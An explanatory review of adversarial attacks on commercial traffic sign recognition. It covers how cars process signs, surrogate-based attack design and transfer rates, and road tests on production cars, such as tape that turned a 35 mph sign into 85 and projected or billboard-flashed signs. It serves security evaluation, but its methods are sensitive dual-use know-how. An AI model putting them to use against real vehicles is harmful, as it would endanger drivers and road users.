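# Testing commercial traffic sign recognition against adversarial signs: the cars tested, the methods used and what vendors disclose

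## How a car reads a traffic sign and how a sign can mislead it

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is a driver assistance function that uses a camera to find and identify road signs, then either displays them or passes them to the car's speed control. The first production versions appeared around 2008 and read only the round speed limit signs common in Europe. Current versions use neural networks, programs that learn to recognize signs from many labeled photographs, and some also read stop signs. An adversarial sign is a real sign altered, or a fake sign made, to cause errors in such a system. Researchers have published adversarial signs since 2017, mostly against academic models. Whether the same signs work on commercial cars depends a good deal on how the car processes the camera's images before it shows a sign on the dashboard.

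Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is now common. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found direct evidence of a windshield camera for TSR at all but Chevrolet and Subaru. The other 13 brands sold about 10.7 million of the roughly 15.6 million vehicles sold in the country that year. The number of vehicles with TSR is probably lower, because a brand may not offer it on every car. Ford, for example, offers its version only on select vehicles, depending on model year and trim. European Union law also requires speed assistance on new cars, which gives manufacturers another reason to fit a camera that reads signs.

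### From camera image to dashboard

The camera usually sits near or behind the rearview mirror (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). It produces a stream of still images, or frames. Wang and colleagues take 20 frames per second as a common rate and estimate that a sign stays in view for at least two to five seconds at normal driving speed. The software therefore gets between 40 and 100 images of a typical sign. As the car approaches, the sign's image grows from a few pixels to a large and fairly sharp shape.

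*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), distinguishes two tasks that the software performs on each frame. Detection locates a sign in the image, normally by drawing a box around it. Classification labels the contents of the box, for example as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Some networks, such as the YOLO family, do both in a single pass, while others, such as Faster R-CNN, propose likely regions before they label them. Both kinds give each box a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score too low.

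Sign recognition systems combine readings from several frames, because glare, a passing truck or a billboard can produce a stray reading in any one of them. Manufacturers seldom publish their rules for doing this, but a research system gives a good idea of them. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that reads temporary speed limits at roadworks. It accepts a limit only after it has tracked the sign for at least 15 consecutive frames and read the same number in at least 80% of them. The pipeline processes roughly 15 frames per second, so this takes about a second.

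On 35 minutes of driving, this system never reported a wrong number and made one false detection, but it caught only about 54% of the limits it should have read. A strict rule suppresses stray readings at the price of some real ones, and it may account for part of those misses. The same pipeline uses a running average to judge whether the car is inside a work zone at all:

new score = 0.3 × confidence in the current frame + 0.7 × previous score

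The system treats the car as inside a work zone once the score rises above 0.70, and as having left once the score falls below 0.45. Starting from zero, one frame at full confidence raises the score only to 0.30, and it takes four such frames in a row to pass 0.70. An adversarial pattern that fools the network for a single frame would therefore not change the output of such a system.

Some cars also compare the camera's reading with a map. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) described a speed limit reader and a plan to combine it with satellite navigation data. The map would supply the limit when another vehicle hid the sign, and the camera would catch roadworks limits missing from the map. A map could also help expose a false sign, such as a very low limit in the middle of a motorway. But a car that always preferred the map would ignore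 every temporary limit, so the designer has to decide which source the car should trust when they disagree, and either choice prevents some errors while allowing others. For most of the brands that Wang and colleagues surveyed, the public material mentions only the camera, but this is weak evidence of what the software does, since a manual doesn't need to list every input.

Finally, the car displays the sign on the instrument cluster, the central screen or a head-up display. The timing depends on the sign. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, a new speed limit appeared only as the car passed the sign, which makes sense because the limit starts there. A stop sign has to appear earlier, while the driver can still brake.

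### Warning, cruise control, self-driving

How much harm a misread sign does depends on what the car does with the reading. The harm is smallest when the car only informs the driver. Tesla's *Speed Assist*, a page of the Model Y manual, describes a speed limit shown on the touchscreen and an optional chime when the driver exceeds it. When the system cannot determine a limit, or is uncertain about one, the screen may show nothing and the warnings do not take effect. An error here means the driver gets a wrong reminder or none, which already happens often without an attacker. Hyde (2026), in *Speed limit warning fail*, reported tests by the British organization Thatcham Research in which an MG ZS displayed the wrong limit one time in four. Anyone testing an adversarial sign must therefore first establish that the car reads the ordinary sign reliably, because otherwise a failure cannot be attributed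 to the attack.

A misread sign can have more serious consequences when cruise control uses the reading to set the car's speed. With Ford's version, if the driver has set a higher speed and the camera reads a 50 mph sign, the set speed drops to 50 mph, adjusted by any tolerance the driver chose in advance, without any action by the driver. Tesla describes a system in which the driver has to touch the speed limit sign on the screen to adopt the new speed.

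A misread stop sign can affect the car's motion more directly. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, from the Model 3 manual, describes a feature that stops the car at stop signs while cruise control or automatic steering is on. The feature relies mainly on cameras and uses map data to improve accuracy. Briefly pressing the accelerator before the car has stopped does not authorize it to drive through the sign. Tesla warns on the same page that the feature may inaccurately detect a stop sign and slow the car unexpectedly, an error that an attacker would try to cause deliberately.

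A self-driving car has no attentive driver to catch a misread sign, but it usually has more information to check the reading against. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, maps an area in detail before it operates there. According to Waymo (2020), its maps include stop signs and speed limits, and its cars match the maps with live sensor data. The cars also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Lidar can help the car recognize that a stop sign in the camera image is only a reflection in a shop window, according to Waymo (2021).

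This seems to conflict with the survey by Pavlitska and colleagues, who write that other sensors such as lidar cannot compensate for camera errors on signs, but the two statements concern different errors. Lidar can show that no solid board stands where the camera sees one, but it is of little use for checking the number printed on a real board. A printed sign with a misleading pattern would pass the lidar check, and a check against the map would be more likely to expose it.

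### Hiding, appearing and misclassification attacks

Adversarial signs exploit a known weakness of neural networks. Modest, carefully chosen changes to an image can change the network's output while a person still sees the same thing. On a road sign, these changes are usually stickers or a printed poster. There are three kinds of attack, which differ in the error they cause.

- A hiding attack makes the system miss a sign that is there. Stickers on a stop sign leave it perfectly legible to a driver, but the network draws no box around it and the car shows nothing.
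- An appearing attack makes the system report a sign that is not there. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a pattern beside a highway that looks like an advertisement or graffiti to people and like a 5 km/h limit to the car, which may then brake hard in fast traffic.
- A misclassification attack makes the system read one sign as another. In an example that Pavlitska and colleagues reproduce, a model reads an altered 100 km/h sign as 40 km/h.

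A hiding attack prevents the system from detecting a sign, while a misclassification attack lets it detect the sign but makes it assign the wrong label. An appearing attack must make the system detect a sign where there is no real one and assign it a particular label. Ma and colleagues point out that stickers on a real sign tie the attack to that sign's location, where a routine inspection may find them, whereas the false sign used in an appearing attack can go on a billboard, the back of a vehicle or a T-shirt.

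### White-box and black-box access

How hard such a pattern is to make depends on how much its designer knows about the target. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the parameters (the numbers that the network learned in training).

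White-box access makes the design a matter of calculation. The simplest method in the survey by Pavlitska and colleagues is the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image x in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and ε is a small step size. Later methods repeat the step many times, and methods for printed signs must also make the pattern work at different distances, angles and light levels. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters.

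Nobody outside the manufacturer and its suppliers normally has those parameters for a production car. An attacker can instead query the system repeatedly and adjust the image after each answer. NIST notes that recent techniques of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for an online service but a very large one for a car, because each query requires putting up a sign and driving past it. The only answer is an icon on the dashboard or no icon.

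Researchers therefore mostly use a surrogate, a public model that stands in for the closed one. They design the adversarial sign with full white-box access to the surrogate, print it, and show it to the target. If the sign also fools the target, the attack has transferred. This should work at least sometimes, because different networks trained on the same task tend to have partly overlapping boundaries between classes, so an image that crosses a boundary in one network may cross it in another. NIST cites research that attributes successful transfer to the vulnerability of the target and the complexity of the surrogate.

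Transfer is unreliable even between academic models. Wang and colleagues list transfer rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, as reported by the inventors of three well-known hiding attacks. A black-box test can therefore prove that a car is vulnerable but not that it is safe. If an attack fails to transfer, the target may be robust, or the surrogate may have been a poor match for it, in which case a white-box attack on the same car might have succeeded.

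### Fooling the model and fooling the car

An adversarial sign can cause errors in the recognition model without causing the whole system to fail. Most academic papers report some average of model-level success, which is the share of camera frames in which the model errs. System-level success means that the whole product fails to show or act on the right sign when the driver or the car needs it.

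If a stop sign with stickers on it is in a car's view for three seconds at 20 frames per second, the car's model sees it in 60 frames. If the model reads the sign correctly in the first 30 frames and misses it in the last 30, the attack's success rate at the model level is 50%. But some cars keep a sign on the display from when they read it until they have passed it, which is called spatial memorization. In such a car, the driver still sees the stop sign in time, so the attack's success rate at the system level is 0%. Wang and colleagues use a case like this to show how much the two measures can differ. In an appearing attack on the same car, a false sign that fools the model for half of the approach gets onto the display and stays there, so the system-level success rate is 100%.

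The arrangement of the errors matters as well as their number. If the stickers worked in every second frame instead of in one block, the car in the example would still display the sign. With the same 50% error rate, a car with a rule like that of Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, which requires 15 frames of unbroken tracking, might never accept the sign unless its tracker bridged the gaps.

False signs can also be less effective against a complete driving system than against the recognition model alone. Ma and colleagues ran their appearing attack on PASS, a platform for evaluating complete driving systems, and counted unnecessary emergency stops instead of frames. Their attack caused a stop every time, while the older attacks they used for comparison caused none. The paper's figures imply that two of those older attacks had succeeded in roughly a fifth of cases in physical tests of the recognition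 models.

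## How test signs are designed without access to the car's software

Researchers optimize an adversarial sign against a surrogate, usually a public detector such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN. A program slightly alters an ordinary sign, computes how the surrogate's output changes, and repeats these steps until the surrogate makes an error.

### The loss and the limit on visible change

For a single image, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wrote the problem as:

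minimize over δ: λ · ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

Here x is the image of the ordinary sign, δ is the change to it, and f(x + δ) is the surrogate's output for the altered sign. The target y* is the wrong answer the designer wants, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. The loss J shrinks as the output gets closer to y*. The term ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily that size counts. Raising λ makes the altered sign less conspicuous but also less effective, to the point that the sign may not fool any system.

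This loss suits a misclassification attack on a classifier, which gives one answer per image. A detector is harder to fool because it gives many answers. YOLO v2, for example, considers 1,805 candidate boxes in every image, and any of them may report the sign. A follow-up paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), therefore defines the loss for a hiding attack as the highest stop sign probability in any box. The program lowers this probability until it falls below the detector's threshold for reporting an object. For an appearing attack, the program has to raise both the confidence that a box contains an object and the probability that the object is the chosen sign.

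Two constraints limit the visible change. A mask confines it to the surface of the sign, since an attacker cannot control the trees and houses behind the sign. The size term keeps the change within the mask small, although size is a poor guide to what people notice. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, point out that a small red circle on a white sign can count as a smaller change than a light gray one, even though a driver would spot the red one at once. The change also cannot be too slight, because some changes that fool a network in a digital image are too faint for a camera to pick up from a real sign.

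### Expectation over transformation

A pattern computed for one image usually stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimizing the average result over many simulated views, a method they called expectation over transformation. In their version the program solves:

maximize over x′: E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn at random from T

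- x is the original image and x′ is the altered one.
- t is one transformation, such as shrinking, rotating or darkening the image, and T is the distribution from which the program draws it.
- t(x′) is the altered sign as the network would receive it under those conditions.
- P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the surrogate gives to y, the label the designer wants.
- d is the visible difference between the altered and the original sign under the same conditions.
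- λ again weighs visibility against success.
- E is the expectation, that is, the average over all transformations in T.

The program cannot average over every possible view, so at each step it averages over a small random batch of transformations. In simulation, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images this way, and the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 96.4% of randomly drawn views. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

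Athalye and colleagues found that making an adversarial image work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the image, which makes the change more visible. A sign on a real road has to work under a very wide range of conditions. Simulations can only approximate that range, since nobody can model every effect of weather, printing and camera lenses.

Averaging can also favor a hiding pattern that fails at one distance, which matters because in a car that remembers signs, a single detection may be enough for the car to register the sign. Suppose that with one pattern, the surrogate's confidence that a stop sign is present is 20% at each of four distances. With a second pattern, it is 1% at three distances and 70% at the fourth, for an average of about 18%. Optimizing for the lowest average would select the second pattern, but a detector with a threshold of 25%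 would miss the first sign at every distance and detect the second at one of them.

### What RP2, SIB and FTE add

Three methods built on this idea, RP2, SIB and FTE, matter most here because Wang and colleagues later tried them on four production cars. All three can produce hiding attacks.

The 2017 version of Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) attacked classifiers. Eykholt and colleagues argued that simulated transformations miss some physical effects, so they extended the basic scheme to optimize over real photographs of signs as well, taken at different distances and angles and in different light. They also penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce. The 2018 version extended the method to detectors. In early trials, a pattern failed once the sign moved to another part of the image, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during the optimization. They also added a term that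 favors smooth patterns, because pixelated ones lost their effect at a distance. Outdoors, the resulting stickers hid a stop sign from the surrogate, YOLO v2, in 63.5% of video frames.

*Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB), by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), was presented in 2019. The earlier methods target only the surrogate's final output, and SIB's main addition is to also push the surrogate's intermediate layers away from the features they normally compute for a stop sign. In a test facing the sign at 5 to 25 meters, this raised the success rate against YOLO v3 from 53% to 60%.

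Optimizing against realistic backgrounds, such as roadsides, instead of random ones produced a larger gain, from 31% to 53%. Detectors seem to learn where signs usually stand as well as what they look like. When Zhao and colleagues took the stop sign off its pole, their outdoor success rate rose from 53% to 76.6%, presumably because the pole had helped the detector recognize the sign. For appearing attacks, they nested one pattern inside another on the sign, so that one works from far away and the other from close up.

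Jia, Lu and colleagues introduced FTE in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They added blur and reduced resolution to the simulated transformations, to imitate a camera that shakes and captures distant signs poorly. They also limited the optimization to the detector's candidate boxes that concern the sign, and defined separate losses for hiding, appearing and two kinds of misclassification attack. When they filmed the signs from a car moving at 20 to 30 km/h, the hiding attack fooled the surrogate, YOLO v5, in 96.5% of frames. They also tried two of their signs on one production car.

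### Transfer rates between academic models

The published transfer rates for RP2, SIB and FTE come from quite different tests, so the steep rise from RP2 to the other two may not reflect rapid progress. The SIB and FTE figures match simple averages of results in the original papers.

| Method | Published transfer rate | Results behind the figure | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | One outdoor video of a stop sign with stickers, designed on YOLO v2 and shown to Faster R-CNN | Single result (47 of 249 frames) |
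| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | Eight outdoor results from two surrogates | 9% and 78% |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | Four other detectors, all trained on the same sign dataset as the surrogate | 71% and 98% |

The RP2 figure is the lowest of four in its paper. The same kind of stickers transferred in 58.9% of frames indoors, and a poster covering the whole sign transferred in 40.2% outdoors. SIB's results depended heavily on the surrogate. Signs designed on Faster R-CNN transferred in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, and signs designed on YOLO v3 in at most 46%. The FTE figure benefits from the shared training data, which a real attacker could not count on. It also covers only the hiding attack, and FTE's appearing attack transferred to the same four detectors in 12% to 55% of frames. Jia and colleagues say the gap arises because a hiding attack only has to erase a sign's features, whereas an appearing attack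 has to imitate them.

The papers also used different confidence thresholds for counting a sign as found. The Faster R-CNN version in the RP2 test required 80% confidence to report an object, while Zhao and colleagues required 50% and Jia and colleagues 25%. A high threshold makes a hiding attack easier, although confidence scores from different detectors are not strictly comparable.

Wang and colleagues compared the three hiding attacks more fairly by printing their own versions and testing them outdoors on stop signs, at up to 30 meters, against the same six detectors. The average transfer rates were 42.6% for RP2, 38.9% for SIB and 35.7% for FTE. This order is the reverse of the published one, and the differences are small. Most of the apparent progress between 2018 and 2022 is therefore probably due to easier tests.

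Results from 2025 and 2026 still vary widely, depending mainly on how closely the target resembles the surrogate. In one scenario of *SwitchPatch* (2025), a hiding attack designed on YOLO v3 transferred to YOLO v5 in 50.0% of cases but to EfficientDet, a detector with a different architecture, in only 26.1%. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which places patches along the edges of traffic signs, reports transfer rates of up to 74.0% between classifiers. Signs designed on three of its four classifiers transferred much less often to the fourth, an older network built specifically for German signs.

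*AdvSerial* (2026) reports the largest contrast, in tests on pedestrian detectors. A patch designed on YOLO v5 fooled YOLO v2 in 87.05% of cases, while patches designed on YOLO models fooled Faster R-CNN in only 3.81% to 29.90%. Patches designed on D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, fooled YOLO models in about 74% of cases, but patches designed on YOLO models fooled D-DETR in 16% to 62%. A surrogate that works well for one closed system may therefore work badly for another, and a tester has no sure way to tell in advance.

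Two other results are more favorable to the attacker. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) placed a small infrared display in front of real signs and ran the same images through several models. With a stop sign, the attack failed on most models at 5 meters but worked on most at 10 meters and beyond. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested four ordinary classifiers on photographs of a real speed limit sign with RP2 patches designed on other models. The classifiers misread the sign in 10 of 16 cases. That is a high rate for a method from 2017, but it is based on only four distances, all under five meters.

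### Why a sign may fail to transfer

Architecture is the explanation that researchers give most often, but a production car can differ from a surrogate in at least three other ways.

A pattern designed on a surrogate detector may not work on a car because the two learned from different images. A network learns which details distinguish one sign from another in its training photographs, and an adversarial pattern exploits those details. The datasets that Pavlitska and colleagues list come from different countries and have between 3 and 313 sign classes. A pattern designed on a detector trained on Chinese signs may rely on details that a detector trained on American signs doesn't use. Wang and colleagues therefore used two datasets for their surrogates. COCO is a general collection of everyday objects that includes stop signs, and ARTS is a collection of American traffic signs, which they used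 for speed limits. This brings a surrogate closer to the detector in an American car, but carmakers train on their own images, which outsiders cannot see.

Image processing can also destroy a pattern before it reaches the network. The 2017 version of RP2 fooled a classifier that received a neatly cropped image of the sign, resized to a standard format. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that the same signs did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, which have to find the sign in the whole scene and cannot place the box around it very precisely. The 2018 version of RP2 overcame this obstacle, but a car may add others, such as a different resolution or image compression. Jia and colleagues discuss compression as a possible defense because it removes fine detail, and a car's software might compress images for reasons unrelated to security.

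The third difference is which signs a system can recognize and how readily it reports each one. Morgulis and colleagues trained their surrogate on eight German speed limits. If a car's network also recognizes other signs, a pattern that turns one speed limit into another on the surrogate might produce a third sign in the car, or none. How readily a detector reports a sign also affects hiding and appearing attacks. SIB signs designed on YOLO v3 hid a stop sign from the detector Mask R-CNN in only 9% of outdoor frames, but made it report a false one in 56.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training had made this detector very sensitive to stop signs, so it is hard to hide a real one from it and easy to make it report a false one.

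With so many unknowns, Morgulis and colleagues at first expected fewer than 5% of their designs to transfer to a car, so they screened candidates on a television before printing any. Researchers can also use more than one surrogate. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches optimized jointly on two detectors also substantially weakened detectors not used in the design. A pattern that has to fool two different networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Wang and colleagues took the simpler precaution of making two versions of each sign, one with YOLO v5 and one with Faster R-CNN, which find objects in different ways.

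### Reproducing attacks without their code

Testing a published attack on a car also requires a working implementation of the attack. When Wang and colleagues prepared their tests, no code was available for any of the three hiding attacks. They rebuilt the attacks from the papers, consulted the original researchers, and checked each implementation using the same surrogate model and distances as the original study.

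| Method | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate of the rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The copies of RP2 and FTE come very close to the originals. The copy of SIB is 24 percentage points stronger than the original, so it is better treated as a related attack than as the same one. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the optimization settings and the real-world images used, which the papers do not describe fully enough to copy exactly. The error in the SIB copy would at least not make a car look safer than it is.

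Agreement on these figures is still weak evidence that a copy would behave like the original on a car. The figures measure success against the model used to design the sign, and two patterns that do equally well against that model may perform quite differently on a car. Wang and colleagues' own FTE sign also did much worse in another of their outdoor tests, which used stop signs at up to 30 meters. It fooled the model used to design it in 47.5% of frames on average, and in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 meters. The original FTE study used a 40 km/h speed limit sign and a detector trained on Chinese signs, which may explain part of the drop.

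The older version of RP2, which attacks classifiers, is easier to reproduce because Eykholt and colleagues published its code and models. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) describes an independent reproduction in which the altered signs produced the intended wrong label in 95.6% of images. The classifier read every unaltered sign correctly, although Eykholt and colleagues had reported 91% accuracy on their own test images. The same model's results can therefore differ by several percentage points when the test photographs change.

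## Tests of one production system at a time

Between 2019 and 2025, at least seven studies reported tests of altered or false signs on products that drivers could buy. Each covered one or two products, and in every study at least some of the signs caused errors. The methods differ so much that success rates from different studies often measure different things. Some researchers optimized patterns on a surrogate model and drove past the printed signs for hours, while others showed an ordinary picture of a stop sign on a billboard for less than half a second.

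### Screening designs on a television

Morgulis and colleagues, from the automotive security unit of the electronics supplier Harman, published the earliest of these tests. They altered speed limit signs so that an unnamed production car would read a different limit. They first showed the designs on a television and photographed the screen, so that they would not have to print hundreds of full-size signs to find a few that worked.

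The camera stood 7 to 15 meters from the screen, at angles of up to 45 degrees. From each position, the researchers photographed both the altered sign and its ordinary version. A second classifier, with a different architecture from the surrogates, then classified both photographs. The car's own system would have been ideal for this test, but it worked only while the car was moving.

They gave each design a score called the physical adversarial success rate (PASR):

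PASR = Σᵢ [f(tᵢ(x′)) ≠ y and f(tᵢ(x)) = y] / Σᵢ [f(tᵢ(x)) = y]

- x is the ordinary sign, x′ is the altered sign, and y is the correct speed limit.
- tᵢ(x) is the photograph of the sign from position i.
- f is the second classifier's answer.
- Each square bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 if it is false.

The score is the share of positions from which the altered sign caused an error, counting only positions from which the classifier read the ordinary sign correctly. Without that condition, a design could score high merely because the camera had a poor view of the screen. One altered sign, photographed from 28 positions, scored 0.96, which is consistent with 27 errors in 28.

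Morgulis and colleagues scored about 1,500 designs covering many pairs of original and target speed limits, such as a 50 km/h sign that the car should read as 100. About 100 scored above 0.9. From these they chose a small set by hand, looking for high scores and a mix of faint and obvious changes, and printed it at full size. They had restricted the changes to shades of gray, which a passer-by might take for wear or sun damage.

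The score is an imperfect guide to the road test because it counts any wrong answer from the second classifier, whereas each design was meant to produce one particular wrong limit. A design could therefore score well on the television by causing a different error from the intended one.

### The track test

Morgulis and colleagues placed the printed signs among ordinary ones around a test track in Israel's Negev desert. They drove the car past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, varying its position in the lane, over several hours as the light changed. They read the system's output from the car's internal data network and filmed the drive with a separate dashboard camera.

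When the car passed an altered sign, one of four things happened: it read the original limit, it reported the false limit the sign was designed to produce, it did not react, or its sign recognition froze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted the false limit and the freeze as successes. By that measure, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

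The researchers had not expected the freezes and could not explain them without access to the software. A freeze may be more harmful than a single misreading. In a one-minute freeze at 70 km/h, a car would travel more than a kilometer without showing the driver a new reading from any sign.

They counted a missing reaction as a failed attack, arguing that ignoring a manipulated sign is a valid response. That is debatable, because these signs began as real speed limits, and a blank display fails to show the driver a real limit. By the criteria of most later studies, that would be a successful hiding attack, so the share of printed signs that caused some kind of error may have been higher than 40%.

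However, the figure applies only to signs that had survived two rounds of selection. If 40% of the roughly 100 high-scoring designs would have worked on the car, that would be about 40 of the original 1,500, or less than 3%. This is consistent with the transfer rate of under 5% that Morgulis and colleagues expected at the start, although some of the rejected designs might also have worked. A low transfer rate is therefore weak protection against someone who can easily screen designs.

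### Stickers and tape on speed limit signs

The cybersecurity firm McAfee also began with patterns designed on its own model but ended with a much simpler method. Its *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes stickers that made a classifier connected to a webcam read a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. Randomly placed stickers did not fool this classifier, so the effect depended on the design.

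McAfee then tried the stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a camera system with the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver assistance technology. The stickers worked almost immediately and repeatedly, and the system read the 35 mph sign as 85 mph. To find out how few stickers the attack needed, the researchers went from four down to a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. The car still displayed 85, and many people who looked at the sign did not notice the change.

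No program had to optimize the tape, so it is hardly an adversarial pattern in the sense of the earlier attacks. It makes a 3 look somewhat more like an 8, and the camera apparently read it as an 8. The webcam classifier misread the sign as 45, while the car misread it as 85. The attack may therefore have worked on the car less because it transferred from McAfee's model than because the camera itself has trouble with altered digits. A tester whose surrogate attack fails has still not tested simpler alterations, which an attacker can find by trial and error on the car itself.

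McAfee also checked whether the error affected the car's speed. On one Tesla, the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever to make the car adopt the limit it had read, and the car began to accelerate toward 85 mph. The driver braked well before the car reached that speed. The figure in the headline of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) is the full difference between the two limits. The effect seemed to be limited to the first version of Tesla's adaptive cruise control, where the driver had to double-tap the lever and had a chance to notice the wrong number first.

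### A hiding attack on an unnamed car

Jia and colleagues, who developed FTE, tested two of their signs on a new production car in 2022. The car recognized only speed limits and displayed a limit only after passing the sign. Both test signs were altered 40 km/h signs, made to the material and size standards for real traffic signs. One carried a hiding attack, and the other carried a misclassification attack meant to make the car read any limit except 40.

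The car displayed 40 after passing the ordinary sign, but not after passing either of the altered ones. Jia and colleagues counted both attacks as successful because the correct limit did not appear. The missing 40 shows an error, but it does not by itself show that the car read the misclassification sign as a different limit. The car may instead have failed to detect it, as in the hiding attack.

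These two attacks had also transferred best between academic models. The hiding attack succeeded most often, followed by misclassification as any other sign, which worked in about 75% of frames on average. The appearing attack and misclassification as one chosen limit did much worse, with the latter averaging about 27%. The result on the car therefore fits the pattern from the academic tests, but it doesn't show how the two weaker attacks would have done on the car.

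According to Wang and colleagues, the FTE study tried each attack on the car only once. This is a serious limitation for a hiding attack, because cars sometimes miss ordinary signs. In Thatcham Research's tests, the MG ZS made errors one time in four. A car with that error rate would fail on two signs in a row about one time in 16 without any attack, if its errors were independent. The single correct reading of the ordinary sign does not rule out such chance failures. Wang and colleagues later tried their own FTE signs on four other cars and fooled none of them, although differences in the cars and signs could also explain that.

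### Projected signs and brief flashes

In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, a 2021 workshop paper, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested the Mobileye 630 PRO. This add-on has a windshield camera and a small display, and it warns the driver but does not control the car. The researchers projected pictures of traffic signs onto surfaces near the road, without optimizing any pattern against a neural network.

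They mounted the device in a Renault Captur and drove toward a projection screen at about 25 km/h. Then they changed one property of the sign at a time:

- **Size.** The device did not detect signs smaller than 16 cm across. It detected larger ones from about 5 to 16 meters away.
- **Color.** It accepted every color scheme they tried, including a black-and-white speed limit sign.
- **Shape.** It rejected a speed limit in all seven wrong shapes, which included a triangle, a hexagon and a star.
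- **Duration.** A projection lasting 100 milliseconds was enough. Shorter ones failed, probably because the camera takes a limited number of frames per second.
- **Light.** With 20 drives for every hour of the day, the attack worked at all hours but worked best in the evening and at night. The projector's brightness may account for much of this difference.

The results on color and shape suggest that the device relied on a sign's outline to decide whether it was a speed limit. A picture in the wrong colors may look false to a driver, but the device may still accept it as long as it keeps the outline of a real sign.

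Nassi and colleagues also projected speed limit signs with 21 unusual numbers, including single digits and values up to 200. The device ignored 15 of them and read the number 5 correctly. It misread the other five, displaying 60 for 69, 70 for 71, 80 for 88, and 110 for both 180 and 190, probably because it could only output limits from a fixed set. Nassi and colleagues conclude that the system classifies incorrect speed limits as similar real ones instead of ignoring them. Their results only partly support this, since the device ignored most of the numbers.

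For a more realistic test, they mounted the projector on a drone and projected a 90 km/h sign onto a building while the car drove through a city. The device displayed 90 on a road with a limit of 30. This single demonstration shows that the attack can work on a street, but not how often it would succeed.

*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a related study by largely the same group, tested a Tesla as well as a Mobileye device. ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems. According to Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), the researchers inserted a few frames of a stop sign into the video on a digital billboard, to imitate an attacker who had hacked it. An image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled a Tesla with HW3, the company's newest driver assistance hardware at the time, and an eighth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye device. The researchers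 developed an algorithm to find the parts of a video frame where people would be least likely to notice the sign.

The figure for the Mobileye device is close to the 100 milliseconds that Nassi and colleagues found for the 630 PRO. At 20 frames per second, 100 milliseconds is two frames, and 0.42 seconds is about eight. The roadworks research pipeline described earlier requires 15 frames, or about a second, before it accepts a speed limit, so it would have rejected both images. The cameras' actual frame rates may differ, but these products seem to have accepted signs that were visible for much less time than that pipeline requires.

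An attack with a plain picture of a sign avoids the problem of transfer almost entirely, because a product that can recognize a real stop sign will probably recognize a good picture of one, whatever its architecture or training data. Making the network more robust to adversarial patterns would therefore do little to stop such an attack. The system would need to check whether the sign is a plausible object in a plausible place, for example by testing whether it stays visible as the car approaches.

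### Signs made by image generators

Since 2024, researchers have also tested false signs made with diffusion models, which generate pictures from text descriptions. In the Natural Denoising Diffusion (NDD) attack, the attacker prompts a model for a stop sign with an important feature changed, such as the color or the lettering. Object detectors often still identify the result as a stop sign. With one image generator, five detectors found a stop sign in an average of 88% of the images with altered lettering. In a survey, 7% of people saw a stop sign in such images, compared with 65% for photographs of real stop signs.

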